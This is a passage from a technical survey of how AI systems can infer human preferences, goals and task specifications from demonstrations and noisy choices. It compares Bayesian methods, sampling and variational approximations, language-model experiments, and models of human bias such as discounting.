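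A specification with n clauses has 2^n combinations of true and false, and only one of them makes every clause true. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely, so the specification has a 1 in 2^n probability of being satisfied by chance. If a demonstration satisfies two candidates, one with five clauses and one with three, it favours the longer one by 2^5 ÷ 2^3 = 4 to 1. They set the penalty for violating a candidate so that one violation would cancel four satisfying demonstrations.

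The method applies the *size principle*, which comes from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) also uses it. When two hypotheses fit the data, the more restrictive one is more likely. If someone draws 3, 7 and 2 at random from a range that is either 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, those draws are 1,000 times as likely under the smaller range, because each has a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/100.

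Assuming that chance satisfies every clause half the time is crude, because "the ceiling never falls down" then counts as much as a clause that takes care to satisfy. After ten demonstrations, adding the ceiling clause to a specification would multiply its likelihood by 1,024, while using the clause's true chance rate would leave the likelihood almost unchanged. The designer therefore has to keep such clauses off the list.

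Shah and colleagues' method uses 10,000 samples to estimate a probability distribution over many specifications, whereas the 2017 search returns only the best one. Their method can also learn from demonstrations labelled unacceptable. In simulations, an agent had to visit certain places, sometimes in a set order, while avoiding threats. With ten or more demonstrations, the true rule was among the five most probable candidates in two of the three scenarios. In the scenario with a fully fixed order, Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignored the number of clauses. It did worse because it favoured simple, uninformative rules that every demonstration happened to satisfy.

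The researchers then recorded six people setting a dinner table, 71 times in all. The true specification required people to put out the right pieces, keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. The inferred specifications shared over 90% of their clauses with the true one. But under a prior that favoured long sequences, the most probable specification also required the fork to go down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for that order, and four of the 71 demonstrations broke it.

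A robot that requires the fork to go down first will still set the table properly, but if its job is to check other people's work, it will reject good work by anyone who starts with the spoon.

The last test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, in which an expert judged whether the pilots had met each of three objectives. On exercises held back from training, the method scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, because they tended to predict the most common outcome every time. The inferred rules again contained extra conditions. The rule for keeping losses to 25% also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because they usually did so in successful exercises.

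### Why the narrowest rule tends to win

Favoring specifications that chance would rarely satisfy predictably produces these extra conditions. If five demonstrations satisfy both a rule and an irrelevant condition that random actions would satisfy half the time, adding the condition to the rule halves the probability of satisfying it by chance and multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by 2^5 = 32.

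A rich candidate set will contain many conditions that fit the demonstrations by coincidence. Suppose it has 1,000 irrelevant conditions, such as "the radio is on when the person picks up the stapler", each with a chance rate of 0.5. About 31 of them will hold in all five demonstrations by luck. In the extreme case, the candidate "do exactly what happened in one of these five demonstrations" has a tiny chance rate and scores higher than every sensible rule.

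More demonstrations rule out most coincidences. After 15, the expected number of irrelevant conditions remaining is 0.03. But habits persist however many demonstrations the system sees. The order of the fork and the spoon may be a habit, since it held in 67 of 71 demonstrations.

The other remedy is a prior that favours short specifications. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call good priors essential for avoiding overfitting but leave open how to set them. The prior has to reflect the full length of the description. Picking one condition out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so adding it should divide the prior by about 1,000. That outweighs the factor of 32 from five demonstrations, although the 31 lucky conditions together are still about as probable as the true rule alone. A specification that copies the demonstrations gains nothing, because a record of 100 coin-toss choices has a chance rate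 of 1 in 2^100 but takes about 100 bits to write down.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) use a prior of this kind in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, but no longer go through a fixed list of candidates. Their method starts with one candidate rule and looks for a sequence of events that would make the demonstrations less surprising if it were relabeled from satisfying the rule to violating it, or the reverse. It then finds a simple rule that fits the new labels, and repeats. In small grids, it identified the task from one or two demonstrations.

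Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for the smallest formula that classifies the examples within a set error tolerance, without rewarding formulas that chance would rarely satisfy. Their method needs examples of bad behaviour as well as good, because otherwise it would choose a trivial formula that accepts everything. If a sensor might have misread one fact, the method considers every version of the recording that differs by one fact, and the formula has to fit at least one of them. The method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. But a person going about their day rarely supplies labelled examples of what they don't want, and without those examples the chance rate is still useful for ruling out trivial formulas.

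### What counts as random

The chance rate depends on how the designer describes the person's actions. If the actions are "clear the desk" and "mend the shelf", a random choice clears the desk half the time, so five desk choices are 2^5 = 32 times as likely under the specification "clear the desk" as under chance. If the designer lists three ways of mending the shelf as separate actions, a random choice clears the desk only a quarter of the time, and the same five choices are 4^5 = 1,024 times as likely. This is the near-copy problem again. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' 2021 method excludes it by initially assuming that no two actions are interchangeable.

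The chance rate also depends on the length of time considered. Suppose random activity has a 10% chance of clearing the desk in any hour. The chance rate is then 0.1 over one hour but 0.65 over ten. Five clear desks favor the specification by a factor of 100,000 in the first case and 8.5 in the second, even if the person took the same few minutes to clear the desk each time.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody behaves like a random agent. A person asleep on the sofa for eight hours satisfies "never touch the jigsaw" the whole time. An agent acting at random for that long would almost certainly touch it, so the method leads us to infer that the sleeper cares a great deal about the jigsaw. A better baseline would be what people do when they have no stake in the result, but the designer would have to learn that from data about people.

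### Weighing utility functions in PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a related score for utility functions. It is part of a protocol called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, under which an AI system would work out its user's utility function and then act on it. The blog post *PreDCA* gives the formula:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) ÷ P(a random policy does at least as well as the person's, according to U)

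A utility function U is probable if it is simple and if few random policies would score as well on it as the person's own policy does. A policy is a plan for how to act in every situation. The simplicity of U depends on its Kolmogorov complexity K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

Suppose one utility function rewards only a clear desk. It takes 10 bits to write down, and one random policy in 1,000 scores as well on it as the person does. A second function also rewards the jigsaw. It takes 15 bits, and one random policy in 10,000 scores as well on it as the person does. Because a random policy is 10 times less likely to match the person on the second function, that function's relative probability is multiplied by 10, but its extra 5 bits divide it by 32. The first function is therefore 3.2 times as probable as the second.

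For a rule that a policy either satisfies or violates, in a deterministic world, the denominator is the chance satisfaction rate. The formula then matches the 2017 likelihood for one successful demonstration, combined with a simplicity prior. But Kosoy's version also accounts for how well a policy does, not only whether it succeeds.

The post explains why the formula needs a penalty for complexity. A table fits an exact description of itself extremely well, and almost nothing else would fit as well, so a score based on rarity alone would imply that the table wants to be that way. Because a full description of the table is very long, the factor 2^(−K(U)) cancels the advantage from rarity.

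Another difficulty in the post is that infinitely many programs could have produced the observed behaviour. The protocol picks the one with the highest value of g − K(U), where g is minus the logarithm of the denominator. This selects the explanation under which the person is pursuing a simple goal most effectively, which suits a skilled person with clear aims. But a person who wants the shelf mended and keeps botching the job would score badly on that goal, and the protocol would search for some other goal that the botched shelf serves better.

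The post presents these formulas as definitions for a system to approximate. No program can compute K(U) in every case, and the system never observes a complete policy. It has to reconstruct one from traces of what the user did before the system existed, and people can erase or fake those traces.

The formula still needs a definition of a random policy. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define a similar measure of intelligence relative to a baseline mixture of policies, and suggest weighting the baseline towards simple ones. This would help with the sleeper on the sofa. "Do nothing" is one of the simplest policies, so a baseline weighted this way would often leave the jigsaw alone, and the sleeper leaving it alone would no longer be strong evidence that they want it intact.

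## Computing the updated belief

With two candidates, the update takes a few lines of arithmetic. The same calculation works for hundreds of candidates, as long as the system can quickly score every option under each one. In longer tasks, scoring takes so much computation that the system has to approximate.

### Enumerating every candidate

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a task small enough to solve exactly. An assistant recommends flights to a simulated user for five rounds. In each round, it sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user picked.

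Every flight has four features, scaled from 0 to 1: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 means a strong preference for low values. That makes 5^4 = 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues leave out the combination in which every weight is 0, since that user would have no preferences. The remaining 624 candidates start with equal probability.

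The simulated user always picks the flight with the highest score. The exact calculation, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, therefore uses a likelihood of 1 if the chosen flight scores highest under a candidate and 0 if it doesn't. This is the softmax rule with an infinite β.

Suppose the three flights leave at the same time, so that departure time makes no difference.

| Flight | Duration | Stops | Price |
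|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The user picks B, the short and expensive flight. The next table shows the update for four candidates that ignore stops, each starting with a probability of 0.25. The last column shows what a softmax likelihood with β = 4 would give instead.

| Weights on duration and price | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Belief, all-or-nothing | Belief, softmax |
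|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.021 |
| −1 and 0 | −0.90 | −0.20 | −0.50 | 0.5 | 0.507 |
| −1 and −0.5 | −0.95 | −0.65 | −0.70 | 0.5 | 0.326 |
| −1 and −1 | −1.00 | −1.10 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.146 |

The full calculation repeats this for all 624 candidates. That means computing 1,872 scores per round, which takes almost no computer time. But with eight features, there would be 390,624 candidates.

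The Assistant averages each weight over its belief and recommends the flight that scores highest with those averages. After the choice of B, the all-or-nothing averages are −1 for duration and −0.25 for price. The recommended flight has the highest expected score, and it is usually but not always the one the user is most likely to choose. Qiu and colleagues' claim that no system could be more accurate than the Assistant is therefore slightly too strong.

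On new sets of three flights, the Assistant matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Some uncertainty must remain, because five choices among three flights have only 243 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish all 624 candidates. No number of rounds can separate a few of the candidates. For example, a user with a weight of −1 on duration and 0 on everything else always picks the same flight as a user with a weight of −0.5 on duration and 0 on everything else.

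### When each candidate needs its own plan

A flight's score depends only on the flight, but a single step in a longer task is valuable mainly for what it makes possible later. The likelihood therefore uses the step's *Q-value*, which is the reward for taking it now plus the value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × value of the best action in the next state

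The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the person has time for one job and needs a drill to mend the shelf. They can clear the desk now, or fetch the drill and do a job in the next step. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 4. If the shelf matters more, fetching the drill is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and clearing the desk is worth 0.5, so the person fetches the drill with probability 0.83.

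If the desk matters more, clearing it now is worth 1. Fetching the drill is still worth 0.9, because the person could put it down and clear the desk in the next step. In that case, they fetch the drill with probability 0.40. Seeing the person fetch the drill raises the belief in "shelf matters more" only from 0.50 to 0.67, and seeing them then mend the shelf raises it to 0.94.

To get those figures, the system had to plan separately under each candidate. Here that meant looking one step further, but a real chore has many steps. One problem in the 2020 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues has 20 candidate goals and about 10^30 possible states. If the reward for each state can be any number, there are infinitely many candidates, so the system can't list them.

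### Sampling reward functions

Instead of scoring every candidate, a system can draw a sample of them in proportion to their posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir do this with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Start with a random reward function on a grid and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one under the neighbour. If it isn't, update it with a few steps of planning that start from the old policy.
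4. Divide the neighbour's posterior probability by the current one. Move to the neighbour if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Go back to step 2, recording each reward function along the way.

If a neighbour is a quarter as probable as the current reward function, the algorithm moves there one time in four. Over a long run, the share of time it spends near any reward function approaches that function's posterior probability. Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. Step 3 saves time because a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly, if at all.

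Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for N states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk gets within an error of ε in a number of steps proportional to N² × log(1/ε). The proof requires rewards no larger than about 1/N. With β fixed, rewards that small make every choice look nearly random, so the guarantee covers only weak evidence. Ramachandran and Amir say the requirement hardly matters because one can rescale the rewards afterwards, but rescaling doesn't extend the guarantee to stronger evidence.

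Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning by turning the calculation around. Their method, ValueWalk, samples Q-values and works out the rewards by subtraction:

reward now = Q(state, action) − γ × value of the best action in the next state

In the drill example, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is right because fetching a drill earns no reward in itself. The subtraction is also smooth enough for ValueWalk to compute the posterior's gradient and make long jumps that still land on probable values.

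The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample, meaning a sample as informative as an independent draw. The middle row is PolicyWalk with the same long jumps.

| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with long jumps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, PolicyWalk would take nearly three days to produce 1,000 effective samples for the largest grid, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' answers on the smallest grid and found matching posteriors.

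Unlike a single best estimate, the samples also show how rewards depend on one another. In the nine-state grid, the demonstrator always headed for an exit square. The exit might have been rewarding, or every other square might have been unpleasant enough to make leaving worthwhile. The samples included both explanations, and the exit's reward was negative only when other squares' rewards were negative too.

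ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. It took 2 to 19 hours to learn from demonstrations of three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft.

### Following imperfect plans with particles

A household system can't spend hours on each update while the person is working. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) to update the belief during the task. It uses a *particle filter*, which represents the belief as a collection of weighted guesses, or particles. Each particle contains a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

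The plans come from the study's model of a person with limited foresight. SIPS draws a random limit on how much the person searches, and the search sometimes follows a less promising route. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends a particle's plan only if the plan has run out or something unexpected has happened. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the observation under that plan.

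Suppose ten particles represent the goal of clearing the desk and ten represent the goal of mending the shelf. The person walks to the toolbox. Eight of the shelf plans and two of the desk plans include that step, so the other ten particles lose nearly all their weight. The belief in the shelf goal becomes about 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.8.

A particle filter can lose the correct goal if all the particles that hold it make bad predictions early on. When too few particles carry most of the weight, SIPS copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. It can also try switching particles to goals that now look close, which may bring back a goal it had dropped.

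Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a method that computed a softmax policy for every goal by sampling states at random, then applied Bayes' rule exactly. Accuracy here is how often a method ranked the true goal first, measured three-quarters of the way through the task.

| Task | Goals | SIPS accuracy | Exact-update accuracy | SIPS seconds per step | Exact-update seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
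| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Reaching a gem behind locked doors | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The exact method did best on the taxi task, which has only 125 states. On the gem and server tasks it did no better than guessing, because its planning had not converged and exact Bayesian updating can't correct for bad Q-values. A third version was given the states the person would visit and planned only around those. It was more accurate than SIPS on all four tasks at this point, but no real observer would have that information in advance.

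The simulated people in these tests used either perfect plans or the same planning model as SIPS, with the same settings. With five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time on the gem task and 73% on the block task. In a pilot with eight participants, its beliefs correlated at 0.89 with the average human inference, compared with 0.51 for the softmax method. One reason is that softmax treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly ordinary mistake, so it updates too little when somebody turns back for a key.

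### Fitting a simple distribution

Variational inference assumes that the posterior has a simple shape, such as a bell curve, and adjusts that shape to fit the evidence. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Q-values, again to avoid repeated planning. Its method, QVIRL, uses a neural network to give each Q-value an average and a spread, and to determine how the Q-values vary together.

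Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = −(log-likelihood of the demonstrations) + (KL divergence of the inferred rewards from the prior)

The first term favours Q-values that predict what the person did. The second penalises moving the rewards away from the prior without good reason.

Two steps have no exact formula. The first is finding the value of the best next action, which is the largest of several values that each follow a bell curve. That maximum doesn't follow a bell curve itself, so QVIRL combines the values two at a time and approximates each result with a bell curve. The second is computing the softmax probability when the values are uncertain. If clearing the desk is worth exactly 0.5 more than mending the shelf and β is 4, the probability of choosing the desk is 0.88. If 0.5 is only the average estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, QVIRL's approximation lowers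 the probability to 0.79.

The tests used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each. The main comparison was with AVRIL, a variational method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021. AVRIL represents uncertainty about the rewards but uses a single estimate of each Q-value. The tests used ValueWalk's samples in place of the true posterior. The return in the last column is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the best possible behaviour.

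| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return from acting on the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow because fixing the Q-values also nearly fixes the rewards. This matters for any system that uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask next. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose method chooses which demonstrations to request, reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were unreliable and therefore returns to sampling.

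QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for the grids, the spacecraft and a driving task. It also learned from raw screen images of Atari games on a graphics processor, taking about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders. In all these tests, the demonstrators were programs that followed the softmax rule, and QVIRL was given their β. The good intervals therefore show that the approximation works when the model of the person is correct.

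### Language models as updaters

Language models can propose candidates for another program to weigh, or attempt the whole inference themselves. Qiu and colleagues tested eight models on the flight task without extra training. After five rounds, the models' accuracy ranged from 37 to 58%, compared with 33% for guessing and 81% for the Bayesian Assistant. The best model, Llama 3 70B, needed five rounds to match the Assistant's accuracy after one.

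Most of the models barely improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step, describing the flights in numbers, or continuing for 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. People also struggled with the task. The 720 participants who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%.

Some of the models' errors came from how they used the evidence to make a recommendation. When Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the user's preference for each feature and had a separate program pick the flight from those ratings, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy rose from 42% to 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 51% to 57%.

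The researchers then trained three smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each candidate user. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call *Bayesian teaching*, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table shows the final accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B.

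| Task | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on the Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, followed the same order on every task. The Assistant's guesses, even wrong ones, teach a model better than right answers do. They depend only on the choices seen so far, so they show the model what to conclude from those choices. In the first round, nothing in the conversation indicates what the user wants, so a model trained on the true answer is learning to produce something it can't work out.

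The models were trained only on flights, so their gains on hotels and shopping are transfer. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but three of its four features are new. Web shopping is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products and the range of possible wants is too large for the exact method. Models trained directly on shopping conversations still did better on that task than models trained on flights.

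Qiu and colleagues also collected choices from 500 people, who first stated their preferences and then picked flights. Every method did much worse on them than on simulated users, mainly because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The language models trained with Bayesian teaching outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the language models cope better with noise. But the Assistant was easy to beat, because its all-or-nothing likelihood permanently eliminates the right candidate after one careless choice.

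### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could imitate the Assistant's recommendations without representing anything like the Assistant's belief. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. They measured how often each version agreed with the Assistant's recommendation, whether or not the user would have agreed with it. Agreement was 0.84 after Bayesian teaching and 0.69 after training on true answers, while the untrained model stayed near the chance level of 0.33.

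Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence comes in. Consistent with this, shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one also made no significant difference, but replacing three significantly lowered agreement for both versions. The version with Bayesian teaching made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version.

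Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the Assistant's belief from a model's internal activity. The probes could first recover the belief in the middle layers, around 15 to 25 of 42. They were more accurate when the model had been trained with Bayesian teaching, but they also found a weaker version of the belief when it had been trained on true answers.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's activity directly. They blended in a pattern associated with a particular preference, such as liking low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the Assistant's would have and stayed the same when it wouldn't. The version with Bayesian teaching got this right 77% of the time, counting the two kinds of case equally, while the other version scored 52%, close to chance. Random patterns of the same size had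 almost no effect.

The two versions differed in both the quality of their beliefs and how well they used them. Blending patterns from the Bayesian-taught version into the version trained on true answers raised the latter's score from 52% to 61%, well short of the Bayesian-taught version's 77%. The researchers also used probes to read out each version's belief, then calculated the recommendation from it with the Assistant's formula. This raised agreement from 0.69 to 0.78 for the version trained on true answers, but only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the Bayesian-taught version, which was already using nearly everything the probes could find.

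The model doesn't seem to update round by round, though. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted the flow of information so that each round could build only on the one before, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they instead had the model gather evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell only to 0.68. Both restrictions lowered agreement, so neither fully describes the model's method.

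### Results from newer models

The flight results come from Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024 and 2025, so they are poor evidence about what current models can do. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4, on a related problem. The models received between 10% and 100% of the steps in a plan and had to assign a probability to each goal in a list. An answer counted as correct if the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

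| Method | Accuracy with 10% of steps | Accuracy with all steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| Conventional program | 45% | 99% |

The conventional program counts how many of each goal's required steps have already happened, and takes a few seconds. GPT-OSS-20B's lead with little evidence is partly due to ties, since it tied about five goals for first place on average, compared with 1.3 for the program. With all the steps visible, its average also fell to 1.3. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed with more evidence, like that of the untrained models in the flight task.

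Surprisingly, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, and the amount of working may partly explain why. GPT-OSS-20B generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, and GPT-5.4 about 1,200. The instructions also asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that did no reasoning beforehand had to give its numbers without working them out. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether reversing the order would help. Length alone isn't enough, because Qwen 3.5 9B generated even more text and reached only 25% with all the steps visible, often returning no usable answer.

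## Noisy and biased choices

Most of the calculations so far have assumed a β of 4, under which a person picks the job they care about more 88% of the time. If the real person does so less often, the system updates too strongly on every choice.

Suppose the person picks the desk on four days and the shelf on one. With β at 4, each choice changes the odds by a factor of 7.4, and the belief in "desk matters more" reaches 99.8%. If the person's true β is 1, each choice should change the odds by a factor of 1.6, and the belief should be 82%.

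Someone with a β of 1 picks the job they care about less 38% of the time. About 7% of such people will pick it on at least four days out of five, and a system that assumes a β of 4 will then assign at least 99.7% probability to the wrong answer. When the system assigns that much probability to an answer about someone with a β of 1, the answer is wrong about 16% of the time. If their β were 4, it would be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

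With an even prior, a majority of desk choices makes "desk matters more" the more probable candidate at any positive β, so a wrong β doesn't change the ranking. It does change how much the choices count against other evidence. If the system had started with a probability of 0.10 on "desk matters more", the same five choices would raise it to 0.98 with β at 4, but only to 0.33 with β at 1. A wrong β also distorts the inferred strength of a preference. If someone picks the desk 62% of the time, a system that assumes a β of 1 will infer that the desk is worth 0.5 more to them than the shelf, while one that assumes a β of 4 will infer a difference of 0.125.

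Guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high, but it slows learning. The system reaches 99.8% confidence once the desk is three choices ahead if β is set to 4, but only after a lead of 12 if β is set to 1.

### Estimating β from the same choices

The system can instead keep a joint belief over β and the specification, as Bobu and colleagues' robot did. Suppose it gives β values of 1 and 4 equal probability. After four desk choices and one shelf choice, its belief in "desk matters more" is 91%, compared with 82% if β were fixed at 1 and 99.8% if β were fixed at 4. The five choices barely change its belief about β, raising the probability that β is 4 from 50% to only 51%.

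More choices help the system infer both β and what the person wants. After 16 desk choices and 9 shelf choices, it assigns a 99% probability to β being 1 and a 97% probability to the desk mattering more. If the designer had fixed β at 4, the system would assign a 99.9999% probability to the desk mattering more.

This works only because both candidates fix the difference in value between the jobs at 0.5. β has no meaning apart from the scale of the values, so the designer has to fix that scale. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, 2020) do so by making the weights in each candidate add up to 1. They interpret a person's reliability as expertise.

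In simulations, people of varying skill steered a robot across a grid with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The robot considered up to 20 sets of preferences, each combined with six levels of skill. After 20 trips, its regret was about 100 times smaller than that of a version that assumed a fixed, wrong level of skill. But the researchers had deliberately picked the wrong level from a different skill group, so the factor of 100 reflects a large error in the assumed skill. Estimating skill also didn't make up for missing candidates. Regret was about six times as large when the list lacked the person's true preferences and skill as when it included them.

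Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also used recordings from an earlier study, in which people drew roads and no-go areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse and then drove a robot across it. Six recordings were usable, and the method rated three of the drivers as fairly skilled and three as less skilled. For all six, a route planned from the inferred preferences was shorter than the one the person had driven. One driver took 176 steps, 40 of them against the direction of a road, while the planned route took 110 steps and never went the wrong way.

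Nobody knew what the drivers really preferred, and a computer's route will usually be tidier than a person's. The method inferred that one driver put no weight on avoiding the no-go areas, although that driver had drawn them and never entered one. A second driver could have been skilled and indifferent to the roads, or unskilled and indifferent to the no-go areas, and one recorded trip was not enough to tell which.

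Bobu and colleagues' study of hand corrections is better evidence from people. In that study, estimating β clearly helped only when the robot lacked the relevant feature.

### False beliefs and temptation

β describes how often a person errs, but many errors lean in one direction. Someone may repeatedly overlook an option, misjudge how hard it is, or take whatever pays off soonest.

*Hyperbolic discounting* is a common model of people's preference for immediate rewards. It divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. Suppose a clear desk is pleasant at once, but a mended shelf is usable only after the glue has dried for two days, and k is 1 per day. Someone who values the shelf at 1 and the desk at 0.5 discounts the shelf to 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33, while the desk is still worth 0.5. With β at 4, they clear the desk 66% of the time.

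A system that ignores discounting will become more and more certain, the longer it watches, that this person cares more about the desk. If it accounts for discounting, one desk choice raises the probability it assigns to "desk matters more" from 0.50 to just 0.59, while one shelf choice raises the probability of "shelf matters more" to 0.91.

If asked today about a free afternoon 30 days from now, the same person would choose the shelf, because the desk would be worth 0.5 ÷ 31 = 0.016 and the shelf 1 ÷ 33 = 0.030. When the afternoon arrives, the desk looks better again.

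Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who discount like this. A *naive* planner doesn't expect to change their mind, while a *sophisticated* planner expects to and arranges things to avoid temptation. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she eats doughnuts instead. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who assumes only random noise can't explain either walk well, since neither is an efficient way to reach anything.

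Their system infers the person's tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise level and type of planning together. From Alice's walk, it infers that she is either very erratic or a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

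In the first of three experiments, 120 people rated explanations for one of these walks. They knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had chosen the café twice before, and they rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as most plausible. In the second, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three most probable kinds of explanation were the same as theirs.

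The third experiment showed 50 people a walker who ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, reaching it by Beth's long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The café was the choice of 54% of participants, which is weak support because the margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. Like the maze study by Baker and colleagues, the experiment used other people's judgment as the standard. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities.

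The model also assumes that people's real wants are the ones they would have without discounting. Alice's walk fits that assumption, but it also fits the view that she really wants doughnuts and merely feels that she ought to eat vegetables.

### Biases that make choices more informative

A known bias can make preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism, and overestimating one's control over chance events. Their simulated people moved through 20 small random environments, and an observer who knew exactly how they erred inferred which of 64 reward functions they had. After 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight departures, at their most favourable settings, allowed better inference than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted view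 of gains and losses. Extreme settings often made inference worse.

This is because perfectly rational people may act identically under different preferences. Someone who never errs will pick the desk every time, whether it is worth 0.5 more to them than the shelf or only 0.1 more. Someone with a β of 4 will pick it 88% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, so how often they err shows how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases an observer can learn nothing about a reward from perfect choices but can identify it completely by watching noisy ones for long enough.

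The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behavior gave the observer about as much information as narrowing four equally likely candidates to two.

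These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the observer assumed plain softmax noise, inference was often worse than keeping the prior. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases did. A short-sighted person, for example, may take a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further off. An observer who assumes the person considered both will conclude that they value the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one.

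An observer with an approximate model of the bias often did better than one who assumed plain noise. This was true of observers who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong, and of observers who confused two kinds of short-sightedness. These results are encouraging, but every person in the study was a program with exactly one bias. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody can give the system a list of them.

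### Separating wants from errors

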